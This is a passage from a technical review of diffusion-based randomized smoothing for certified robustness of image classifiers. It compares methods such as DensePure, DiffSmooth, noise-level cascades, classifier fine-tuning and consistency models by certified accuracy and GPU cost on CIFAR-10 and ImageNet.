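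Voting raised certified accuracy for both methods at every noise level, but it never raised clean accuracy and often lowered it slightly. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that voting turns narrow majorities into clear ones on easy images but can strengthen a wrong label on hard images. Most of the hard images that switched to a wrong label had not been certified before voting, so losing them did not lower certified accuracy.

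The variant with a single pass after guidance is the most interesting for saving compute. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, its certified accuracy at radius 0 was close to that of the five-vote methods, without any voting. The five-vote methods did better at larger radii, but the gap narrowed as σ increased. Shpilevskiy and colleagues see a trade-off in the guided steps. When the budget runs out, the image contains less noise than the starting point of DDS, so the final estimate has more detail. But some of that detail comes from the diffusion model's earlier guesses, which can turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat. The guided steps help most when the noise is so strong that a single pass alone recovers little. At σ = 1.0, a single pass alone already works well for most images.

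Shpilevskiy and colleagues plot the runtimes on an A100 and note that voting slows the methods. A version with one vote needs up to 20 passes per noise sample, which would take roughly 40 to 80 minutes per certificate at the A800 speeds. For five votes, only the unguided part of the chain must run five times.

### The diffusion model as the classifier

The methods so far use extra passes to give an ordinary classifier a better image. A diffusion model trained with class labels can also classify images itself. To test whether a picture shows a dog, one adds noise to it, gives the model the label "dog" and measures how well the model removes the noise. The predicted class is the one with the smallest error, averaged over many noise levels. The errors provide an estimate of how probable the image is for each class, and Bayes' rule turns these estimates into class probabilities.

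In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that such a classifier is somewhat robust even without randomized smoothing, because averaging over noise limits how quickly its class probabilities can change as the image changes. But the certified radii are small. They can't exceed 0.39, and they averaged 0.156 in the paper's experiments.

For larger certificates, they combined the approach with randomized smoothing. The classifier then has to work on noisy copies, so they adapted it:

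1. Estimate the clean image from the noise sample in one pass.
2. Add further noise to the noise sample, up to each of many higher noise levels.
3. At each level, run the denoiser once for every class and compare its output with the estimate from step 1.
4. Give the noise sample's vote to the class with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences.

The table compares this method with the denoise-then-classify methods on CIFAR-10. It includes both sets of DDS results because Chen and colleagues take their DDS figures from the DensePure paper.

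| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original paper | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| DDS, run by Xiao and colleagues | 73.8% | 56.2% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier, 100 timesteps | 80.7% | 68.8% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Diffusion classifier, 1,000 timesteps | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

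The diffusion classifier with 1,000 timesteps had the highest certified accuracy at every radius. At radius 0.5, it was 6.1 points ahead of DensePure and 7.7 ahead of the original DDS result. Its diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, while the classifier in DDS and DensePure was trained on millions of additional photographs. Replacing the ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier is not enough to produce this gain. When Chen and colleagues denoised the image first and then applied an unmodified diffusion classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 53.1%.

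Each noise sample takes up to one pass per class at each timestep. With ten classes, that is up to 1,000 passes for 100 timesteps and up to 10,000 for 1,000 timesteps. Going from 100 to 1,000 timesteps raised certified accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 1,000 timesteps would take up to a million passes per noise sample.

Chen and colleagues reduce this computation in two ways. They use the same noisy images for every class, so chance differences in the noise affect all classes alike and comparing them takes fewer passes. They also use a search that narrows the candidate classes. They report that these changes cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet without lowering certified robustness.

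The method would still need a lot of compute. If the tenfold saving applies to the 1,000-timestep version, about 1,000 passes per noise sample remain on CIFAR-10. At the 0.9 milliseconds per pass that Zhang and colleagues measured for a small CIFAR-10 denoiser, 100,000 noise samples would take about 25 hours per image. On ImageNet, cutting a million passes a thousandfold would also leave about 1,000 per noise sample, two and a half times as many as the full version of DensePure uses.

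## Is it cheaper to vote with the classifier or to choose the noise level per image?

Voting with the classifier takes less compute. It needs no extra denoiser passes, and with a small classifier, five local votes add only about 8% to the time for an ImageNet certificate. Choosing the noise level for each image can take two or three times as long as an ordinary certificate. The two methods solve different problems. Local votes make the labels more consistent at a given noise level, while choosing the noise level per image avoids having to fix one in advance.

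### Denoising once and classifying many times

DensePure repeats the denoising, which is the slowest part of the work. DiffSmooth, the method of Zhang and colleagues, repeats the classification instead:

1. Add noise of strength σ to the image and denoise it in a single pass, as in DDS.
2. Make m copies of the denoised image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation σ′ no larger than σ.
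3. Run the classifier on all m copies and average the class probabilities it gives.
4. Take the class with the highest average as the noise sample's single vote.
5. Repeat for every noise sample, then compute the lower bound on pA and the radius as usual.

The local noise is part of the base classifier, so the radius still depends only on σ and the N votes.

The method needs a classifier trained on noisy images, because step 2 adds noise back to the image and ordinary classifiers fail on it. A noise-trained classifier also does badly on denoised images without the added noise. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT-large on noisy photographs, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% in plain DDS and 77.2% with local noise. One-shot denoised images are blurry, and the added noise makes them look more like the classifier's training images. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues set the local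 noise 0.01 or 0.02 above its nominal level to mask the blur better, but with a ResNet-50 this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 0.6 points.

Local votes don't help without a denoiser. Zhang and colleagues tried them on a ResNet-50 trained at σ = 0.5, adding the local noise directly to the noisy copies. Certified accuracy at radius 0 fell from 56.8% to 32.0% with σ′ = 0.25, and to 2.2% with σ′ = 0.5. At σ′ = 0.5, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71, well above the 0.5 used in training.

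Zhang and colleagues also prove that the full random denoising chain very probably ends within a bounded distance of the original image. The certificates don't rely on this theorem, and its bound is too loose to explain the results. One term in the bound is at least as large as the typical norm of the noise, about 194 at σ = 0.5, so the theorem doesn't show that denoising brings the image closer to the original.

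### What the local votes add in time and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues timed certificates on one RTX A6000, with 10,000 noise samples on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Local votes m | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 564 s | 586 s | 608 s | 672 s | 776 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 97 s | 111 s | 125 s | 169 s | 240 s |

Taking 21 local votes multiplies the time by 1.38 on ImageNet and by 2.5 on CIFAR-10, where the denoiser is much smaller.

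BEiT-large with m = 21 gives the best accuracies, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how long it takes. Its time can be estimated from the A800 runs by Lei and colleagues, in which each additional local vote took about 5.4 seconds per certificate with a 90-million-parameter transformer. BEiT-large has 3.4 times as many parameters. If a pass takes proportionally longer, DDS with BEiT at 224 × 224 pixels needs about 4 minutes per certificate, DiffSmooth with m = 5 needs a little over 5, and DiffSmooth with m = 21 needs about 10, with the local votes taking longer than the denoising.

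The table compares Zhang and colleagues' BEiT results, measured on 500 images, with the original DDS figures. The first and third rows show results for the best setting at each radius.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, best of three settings | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DDS, σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
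| DiffSmooth, best of nine settings | 83.8% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| DiffSmooth, σ = 0.5, σ′ = 0.25 | 79.2% | 71.8% | 63.2% | 52.8% | 0% | 0% |

DiffSmooth has more settings to choose from, because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of σ′ at each σ. Small values worked best at small radii and larger ones at large radii. This extra choice doesn't explain the gain over DDS, because at σ = 0.5 the single setting σ′ = 0.25 beats DDS by 4 points at radius 0.5 and by nearly 15 at radius 1.5.

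DiffSmooth gains only 3.2 to 6.6 points over the higher DDS figures from the DensePure paper. Noise training also accounts for some of the gain, since the noise-trained BEiT comes close to the original DDS figures without a denoiser. Even so, DiffSmooth is within 5 points of DensePure at every radius from 0.5 to 3.0, with one denoiser pass per noise sample instead of 400.

### The equal-budget test

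With m = 21 and 10,000 noise samples, DiffSmooth runs the classifier 210,000 times. To make the comparison with DDS fairer, Zhang and colleagues also ran it with 10,000 classifier passes in total, and therefore fewer noise samples. The last column gives the largest certifiable radius for each number of noise samples at σ = 1.0.

| ImageNet, BEiT-large | Denoiser passes | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 | Largest radius |
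|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, N = 10,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | – | 3.20 |
| DiffSmooth, N = 2,000, m = 5 | 2,000 | 75.6% | 60.0% | 40.1% | 34.9% | 25.7% | 2.70 |
| DiffSmooth, N = 1,000, m = 10 | 1,000 | 76.2% | 60.6% | 40.3% | 34.3% | – | 2.46 |
| DiffSmooth, N = 500, m = 20 | 500 | 75.0% | 59.6% | 40.3% | 31.9% | – | 2.21 |

With N = 2,000, the denoiser runs only a fifth as many times, so Zhang and colleagues understate the savings when they describe the amount of computation as the same. By the estimate above, each certificate would take about one minute on an A800.

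Based on the measured times for a ResNet-50 on the A6000, the saving would be even larger. With N = 500 and m = 20, a certificate would take about 38 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for DDS. Certified accuracy was still 4.8 to 8.8 points higher than that of DDS with an ordinary ResNet-50 at radii from 0.5 to 2.0, though it was 2 points lower at radius 0.

The saving comes from drawing fewer noise samples, which DDS could also do. The local votes add the accuracy that makes the smaller number acceptable. The test doesn't include DDS with 2,000 samples, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the local votes add at equal GPU time.

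The two DiffSmooth entries at radius 2.5 are blank because that radius is above the ceiling for 1,000 or 500 noise samples. The DDS entry is blank because Carlini and colleagues list no result at that radius.

The ceiling also explains most of the drop at radius 1.5, where DiffSmooth scores 53.0% with 10,000 noise samples but only 40.1% with 2,000. The 53.0% comes from σ = 0.5, where 2,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.35, so at that sample count every certificate at radius 1.5 has to come from σ = 1.0. Even with 10,000 samples and 21 local votes, σ = 1.0 reached only 43.0% at this radius. About 10 of the 13 points lost are therefore due to the ceiling, and the other 3 to weaker bounds and fewer local votes. At radius 0.5, the same reduction in noise samples lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

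### A less favourable re-run

Lei and colleagues ran DiffSmooth with the same transformer as in their DDS and DensePure tests, but fine-tuned it separately for each noise level.

| Method | Time per certificate | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| DiffSmooth, m = 5 | 4 min 41 s | 70.1% | 59.7% | 34.7% | 24.8% | 18.0% | 13.8% |
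| DiffSmooth, m = 10 | 5 min 10 s | 70.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 18.0% |
| DiffSmooth, m = 15 | 5 min 35 s | 69.8% | 62.2% | 36.4% | 28.2% | 21.6% | 19.2% |

With five local votes, DiffSmooth took 21% longer than DDS and did worse at every radius. With 15 votes, it did better than DDS at four of the six radii, but by at most 2 points, which could be chance with 500 images. It was still behind by 6.4 points at radius 0 and 5 points at radius 1.0.

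Fine-tuning is a plausible explanation for the disagreement with the original results. In the original tests, accuracy at radius 0 was within about a point of DDS for both ResNet-50 and BEiT-large, while the transformer in the re-run lost 6 points. Lei and colleagues also don't report which values of σ′ they used, and in the original tests that choice changed BEiT's accuracy by up to 11 points at σ = 1.0. The number of local votes can't explain the disagreement, since m = 5 was enough for a clear lead in the equal-budget test. Classifier size is an unlikely cause, since Zhang and colleagues found large gains with both ResNet-50, which is weaker than the re-run's transformer, and BEiT-large, which is stronger. Unlike DDS, DiffSmooth therefore seems to depend on a well-trained noisy classifier and a well-chosen σ′.

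### Trying the strongest noise first

DDS and DiffSmooth both require choosing σ before seeing the image. A diffusion model can denoise at any noise level, so picking the best σ for each image seems natural.

The radius formula requires the same σ for every image near x. If a rule chooses σ based on the image, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ, and the certificate no longer applies. A valid method has to certify the choice of noise level as well as the label.

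In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin choose the noise level for each image with a cascade. They first try to certify the image at σ = 1.0 and return a label if it has a proven majority. Otherwise they try σ = 0.5 and then σ = 0.25, and abstain if no label has a proven majority at any level. All three levels use the same denoiser and classifier.

An attack on the cascade can succeed in two ways. It can take away the majority at the level that gave the answer, or it can create a majority for a different label at a stronger noise level, so that the cascade stops earlier with the wrong answer. The certified radius is therefore the smallest of

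- σₖΦ⁻¹(p), where σₖ is the level that gave the answer and p is the lower bound on the label's share there
- σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − q), for every stronger level σⱼ and every other label, where q is an upper bound on that label's share

Suppose that no label wins a majority at σ = 1.0, and that label A then wins at σ = 0.5 with a lower bound of 0.89 on its share of the votes. The σ = 0.5 result alone would give a radius of 0.61. The radius falls to 0.47 if another label could have up to 32% of the votes at σ = 1.0, and to less than 0.08 if that label could have up to 47%, because a small perturbation could then give it a majority.

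Jeong and Shin divide the 0.1% chance of error by the number of noise levels tried, because it has to cover several tests. That number depends on the votes, so the overall chance of error could exceed 0.1%. Dividing by three from the start would avoid this and barely change the radii.

An image needs 10,000 denoiser passes if the cascade stops at the first level and 30,000 if it reaches the last. At the A800 speed for DDS, these take 3 minutes 52 seconds and 11 minutes 36 seconds. Jeong and Shin measured an average of about 1.5 times the ordinary time on CIFAR-10. The average should be higher on ImageNet, because a smaller share of images get a majority for the correct label at σ = 1.0 (30.6%, compared with 48.6% on CIFAR-10).

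The ImageNet results below use a transformer with 85.2% ordinary accuracy.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, σ = 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DDS, σ = 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| DDS, σ = 1.0 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade, σ = 0.5 then 0.25 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Cascade, σ = 1.0, 0.5, then 0.25 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |

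The three-level cascade is much more accurate than DDS at σ = 1.0, with more than double its accuracy at radius 0. But DDS at σ = 0.5 beats the cascade by up to 12 points at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, using a third of the cascade's maximum number of passes. The two-level cascade makes better use of compute, since it gains 9 points over DDS at σ = 0.5 at radius 0 and stays within a point of it at the other radii.

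The three-level version loses accuracy at intermediate radii because it stops at the first noise level where a label wins a majority. If the top label gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the image gets a radius of about 0.13, even if 95% of its noisy copies would agree at σ = 0.5 and give it a radius of 0.82. Jeong and Shin also describe a rule that certifies at every level and returns the label with the largest radius. This rule often gives a better trade-off, but it requires all three certificates for every image.

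The cascade's other weakness is that a confident mistake at σ = 1.0 ends the search. In a CIFAR-10 test, DDS at σ = 1.0 gave a wrong label a majority on 7.6% of images and found no majority on 43.8%. The cascade reduced the share with no majority to 5.0% but raised the share with a wrong majority to 14.5%. To reduce these mistakes, Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce more varied images when the classifier would otherwise repeat the same wrong label. On ImageNet, the fine-tuning took about four days on eight V100s and raised the three-level cascade's accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5% at radius 0 and from 42.4% to 44.0% at radius 0.5.

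### Predicting the noise level

Dual Randomized Smoothing, from Sun and colleagues, replaces the cascade's fixed order with a learned choice of noise level. A first network, the estimator, chooses the level by a vote over denoised copies of the image. An ordinary DDS classifier then certifies the label at that level.

The estimator is itself a smoothed classifier whose labels are noise levels, so it has its own certified radius. Inside that radius, no change to the image can alter the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the usual formula is valid wherever σ stays constant, so the final radius is the smaller of the estimator's radius and the classifier's. They also formalised the proofs in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer.

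Each of the two certificates gets half of the permitted 0.1% error, which barely reduces the certified radius. In one example, with 100,000 noise samples and σ = 1.0, the radius falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

Computing two certificates per image, with 10,000 noise samples each, takes 20,000 denoiser passes. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured 22.6 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, compared with 14.1 for DDS and an average of 20.2 for the cascade. The increase over DDS is only 60%, probably because the estimator is a much smaller network than the classifier. On ImageNet the denoiser takes most of the time, so the increase should be close to 100% unless the classifier is very large. Doubling the DDS time on an A800 gives nearly eight minutes per image.

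For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues let the estimator choose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, and used BEiT-large as the classifier. The cascade in their table uses the same two noise levels.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| DDS, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
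| Dual, unmodified classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which equal 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, the cascade is 8.2 points ahead.

Plain DDS at σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, with half the denoiser passes and no training. The dual method is ahead only at radius 2.0, which DDS at σ = 0.5 can't certify with 10,000 noise samples. Using the extra passes to double the sample to 20,000 would raise the largest radius it can certify only from 1.60 to 1.70. Choosing the noise level per image is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs some large certificates but can't accept the low accuracy of σ = 1.0 on all the other images.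 For that purpose, the cascade did better at radius 2.0, and the dual method did better at intermediate radii.

The estimator also takes a lot of compute to train. Sun and colleagues labelled each training image with the noise level that gives it the largest radius, which meant running a small certification, with 100 noise samples, on every image at every noise level. On ImageNet, labelling took about 5,400 GPU-hours (42 hours on 128 RTX 4090s), and training the estimator took another 500. On CIFAR-10, an estimator trained on 20% of the images did nearly as well. If the same holds on ImageNet, labelling would take about 1,100 GPU-hours.

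## Can extra training replace compute at prediction time?

Extra training can replace compute at prediction time, and it reduces total compute if enough images need certificates. Lei and colleagues trained one network to do the work of both denoiser and classifier. It certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds on an A800, where DDS takes 3 minutes 52 seconds. By the estimate below, the training takes about 3,400 GPU-hours, and the faster certification saves that much after roughly 54,000 certificates. Lighter training, which adapts only the classifier or only the denoiser, leaves the time per certificate unchanged but can raise certified accuracy without extra denoiser passes.

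### Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

The classifier in DDS is trained on natural photographs but classifies only denoised ones. The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training images, denoise each one in a single pass, and train the classifier a little longer on the results with the original labels. Carlini and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 without changing the diffusion model.

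| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Vision transformer | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning improved the Wide-ResNet by 8.1 points at radius 0.5 and the transformer by 2.5. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet matched or beat the unmodified transformer at every radius above zero, even though it had trained only on CIFAR-10 images. The deterministic chain of 35 denoiser passes also helped the Wide-ResNet far more than the transformer. Both methods seem to reduce a classifier's trouble with blurry denoised images, but fine-tuning happens once, while the chain takes 35 times as many denoiser passes for every certificate.

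Carlini and colleagues say fine-tuning takes negligible compute compared with the original training of the two networks. This is clearly true on CIFAR-10, where denoising and classifying all 50,000 training images takes about a minute at the speed they report for an A100. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and a much slower denoiser. At the A800 speed for DDS, denoising the training set once takes about 8 GPU-hours, and ten epochs (full passes through the training set) with fresh noise each time take about 80. This is less than the 193 GPU-hours needed to certify 1,000 images at three noise levels, but fine-tuning a separate classifier for each level would take about 250 in total.

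Storing a single denoised copy of each image and reusing it in every epoch would save most of this compute, but the classifier would then see only one example of the denoiser's errors per image.

### Which denoised images to learn from

The denoiser's errors have a simple form. If the true noise is ε and the network estimates ε̂, the formula for one-shot denoising gives

x̂ = x + s(ε − ε̂)

where s is the noise level on the denoiser's pixel range. The denoised image is the original plus the error in the noise estimate, multiplied by the noise level. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* names the resulting mismatch a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs in use differ from those it learned from. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised images grew with σ, both in pixel values and in a measure of how different the images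 look.

A denoiser can change what an image shows as well as blur it. If it turns a dog into a cat, training on that image with the label "dog" teaches the classifier to call a cat a dog. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* introduces FT-CADIS, a method that leaves such images out. It makes several denoised copies of each training image and trains the classifier only on those it currently labels correctly. An unadapted classifier mislabels many usable copies at first, so the method repeats the selection at every training step. If no copy is labeled correctly, it keeps the one with the highest score for the correct label.

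FT-CADIS also uses harder examples, but only from images whose denoised copies all pass. It searches for a small change to a copy that shifts the classifier's output as far as possible, then trains the classifier to resist that change. On ImageNet, the method saves memory by updating only about 1% of the classifier's parameters, but the denoiser still has to produce all the training images. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the original DDS.

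The covariate-shift method takes what looks like the opposite approach and seeks out the denoiser's worst errors:

1. Draw random noise, add it to a training image, denoise the result in one pass and compute the classifier's loss, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability.
2. Trace the loss back through the classifier and the denoiser to find how each noise value affects it.
3. Move every noise value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
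4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise and train the classifier on the result.

The extra training changes only the classifier's parameters. The altered noise is not Gaussian, but that doesn't affect the guarantee, because certification uses fresh Gaussian noise and the same procedure as DDS.

FT-CADIS and the covariate-shift method conflict less than they seem to, because both are meant to find difficult images that still show the right object. FT-CADIS checks each image for this, whereas the covariate-shift method relies on taking a small step. On ImageNet it takes only one step, of 0.05 standard deviations per noise value, and according to its paper the step must be small enough to preserve the image's content.

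The ImageNet test used an 87-million-parameter version of BEiT, 10,000 noise samples and 100 test images.

| Classifier in DDS | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 54% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, random noise | 0.5 | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, worst-case noise | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
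| Unmodified | 1.0 | 59% | 54% | 47% | 37% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned, random noise | 1.0 | 67% | 62% | 53% | 47% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned, worst-case noise | 1.0 | 68% | 60% | 57% | 49% | 40% | 29% |

Fine-tuning with random noise provides at least half of the total gain at every radius. It reaches 39% at radius 2.0, about the same as FT-CADIS, though the two studies used different test images. With 100 images, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, and worst-case noise adds at most 7 points. The evidence therefore supports fine-tuning on denoised images more strongly than it supports any particular way of choosing those images.

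The paper also reports average certified radii, which understate the improvement. It defines the average over all test images, with failures counted as zero. Under that definition, the average for the unmodified classifier at σ = 0.5 can't exceed 1.17, because only 73% of images are certified with the correct label and no radius can exceed 1.60. Yet the paper reports 1.250. The certified accuracies are consistent with an average over only the correctly certified images. With failures counted as zero, the averages are about 0.91 for the unmodified classifier, 1.00 after training with random noise and 1.08 after training with worst-case noise. Worst-case training therefore raises the average by 18%, not the 9% implied by the printed figures.

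The paper gives no training time, but it can be estimated from the algorithm. Each training image needs two denoiser passes and one backward pass, which carries the gradient from the classifier to the noise. If a backward pass takes as long as one or two ordinary passes, an epoch takes 25 to 33 GPU-hours on an A800, and ten epochs take 250 to 330. Storing images for reuse can't reduce this time, because the worst noise changes as the classifier learns.

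Five-vote DensePure took about 48 minutes longer per certificate than DDS. Ten epochs of worst-case training would therefore use as much GPU time as the extra denoising for 300 to 400 DensePure certificates. For anyone certifying thousands of images, fine-tuning is probably worth trying before voting.

### Replacing the denoiser

A consistency model could also prevent the blur, because it produces realistic images in one pass. In the deterministic chain, each noisy image follows a fixed path to a clean one. A consistency model learns to jump from any point on that path directly to the clean image. It usually learns this from an existing diffusion model, which supplies the paths. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used such a model as the denoiser in randomized smoothing.

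The paper illustrates the consistency model's advantage over one-shot denoising with an example in which an image is a single number. The only clean images are 1 and −1, and both are equally common. If adding noise with standard deviation 1 gives 0.5, the original was 1 with probability 73% and −1 with probability 27%. One-shot denoising returns the average, 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, which is neither clean image. In general it returns tanh(x/t²), where x is the noisy value and t is the noise level, and this is close to 0 when the noise is strong. The consistency model returns 1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x.

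The example doesn't show that the consistency model recovers more information, because a classifier that assigns positive numbers to one class and negative numbers to the other would give 0.46 and 1 the same label. Realistic output helps only if the classifier is unreliable on images between the realistic ones, and fine-tuning the classifier addresses the same weakness.

A realistic image can have the wrong content, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned the consistency model to reduce the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between the original and the denoised image. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images instead of comparing their pixels. The CIFAR-10 results below are for 500 images with 10,000 noise samples each. EDM is the newer diffusion model that the consistency model learned from.

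| Denoiser | Passes | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model used in DDS | One | 87.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| EDM | One | 87.4% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 40.8% | 32.4% |
| EDM, deterministic chain | Several | 89.6% | 77.0% | 60.4% | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Consistency model | One | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 42.8% | 33.2% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | One | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |

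The fine-tuned model leads DDS by about 5 points on average. At radius 0.5 the lead is 6.8 points, of which 3.2 come from a newer diffusion model, 1.0 from the consistency model and 2.6 from the fine-tuning. The main benefit of the consistency model is that it matches the multi-step chain to within a point at every radius in a single pass. Certifying with it should take about as long as certifying with DDS and a denoiser of the same size.

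Fine-tuning to reduce ordinary pixel distance instead of LPIPS gave no gain at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues had similarly found pixel error to be a poor objective for their custom denoisers. LPIPS also ties the denoiser less closely to one classifier than Jeong and Shin's fine-tuning method does, since their method uses feedback from a particular classifier, here a Wide-ResNet. With that classifier, the two fine-tuned denoisers were within a point of each other at radius 0.5, but with a transformer or a smaller ResNet, the one tuned with LPIPS was about 5 points ahead.

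Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 59.8% to 62.4%, while fine-tuning the classifier raised it to 63.4% and fine-tuning both raised it to 64.8%. They acknowledge that fine-tuning the classifier also takes less training, but users can combine a fine-tuned denoiser with any classifier.

The ImageNet test used 100 images of only 64 × 64 pixels and noise levels of at most 0.25. Accuracy at radius 0 rose from 53% with one-shot denoising to 61% with the consistency model and 69% after fine-tuning. At radius 0.25, the accuracies were 15%, 19% and 21%. A 64 × 64 image has about a twelfth as many pixel values as a standard 224 × 224 input, so the same noise level hides more of the object and the radii can't be compared with those of DDS.

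The experiment also stopped at radius 0.35, while ImageNet papers usually compare methods at 0.5. It doesn't show whether consistency models help at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, where one-shot images are blurriest and wrong content is most likely. Li and colleagues say that no public consistency model existed for 256 × 256 ImageNet images and that they lacked the resources to train one. Even the 64 × 64 version took 120,000 training steps, starting from a public model that required class labels.

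### One network in place of two

Even after fine-tuning either network, every noise sample must still pass through a 552-million-parameter denoiser or a similar one. Lei and colleagues removed the denoiser. Their robust representation consistency model (rRCM) labels a noisy image without first producing a clean one.

The training borrows the central idea of consistency models but applies it to representations, the lists of numbers with which a network summarises an image. It has two stages:

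1. **Pre-training.** Take two versions of an image at neighbouring points on the path from clean to noisy. Train the network to give them similar representations, and to give different images different ones. This stage needs no class labels.
2. **Fine-tuning.** For each noise level used in smoothing, train the network to predict the class labels of noisy images.

Without the requirement that different images get different representations, the network could satisfy the first requirement by giving every image the same one. Since neighbouring points must have similar representations, the similarity extends step by step along the whole path, and a heavily noised image of a dog ends up with a representation close to that of the clean image. Unlike a denoiser, the network never has to fill in fur or background, and it can discard whatever doesn't help to tell images apart.

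The guarantee is the same as in DDS, with one network as the base classifier instead of two.

Lei and colleagues trained versions of rRCM with 90 million and 177 million parameters. They report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet exceeds that of diffusion-based methods by 5.3% on average, and by up to 11.6% at larger radii. However, at radius 0.5, their run of DDS scored ten points below the original version with BEiT-large. A 5.3% average lead therefore doesn't establish that rRCM would beat that stronger version at small radii.

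With 10,000 noise samples, the smaller rRCM model takes 6 seconds per image on an A800 and DDS takes 232, about 39 times as long. The paper's abstract reports an 85-fold reduction in inference compute, which appears to be an average over three methods. DiffSmooth with five local votes takes 47 times as long as rRCM and DensePure with one vote takes 171 times as long, and averaging these with the ratio for DDS gives about 86. DensePure raises the average a great deal, so the relevant figure for someone choosing between rRCM and DDS is 39.

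Almost all of that speed comes from dropping the denoiser. Ordinary smoothing with a noise-trained classifier takes 8 seconds for 10,000 noise samples, about as long as rRCM. The long pre-training is needed for accuracy, since ordinary noise-trained classifiers did much worse than DDS at small radii.

rRCM can also use the time it saves to certify larger radii. At 0.6 milliseconds per noise sample, it processes 100,000 samples in about a minute, a quarter of the time DDS needs for 10,000. Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the largest certifiable radius at σ = 1.0 from 3.20 to 3.81.

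### How many certificates repay the training?

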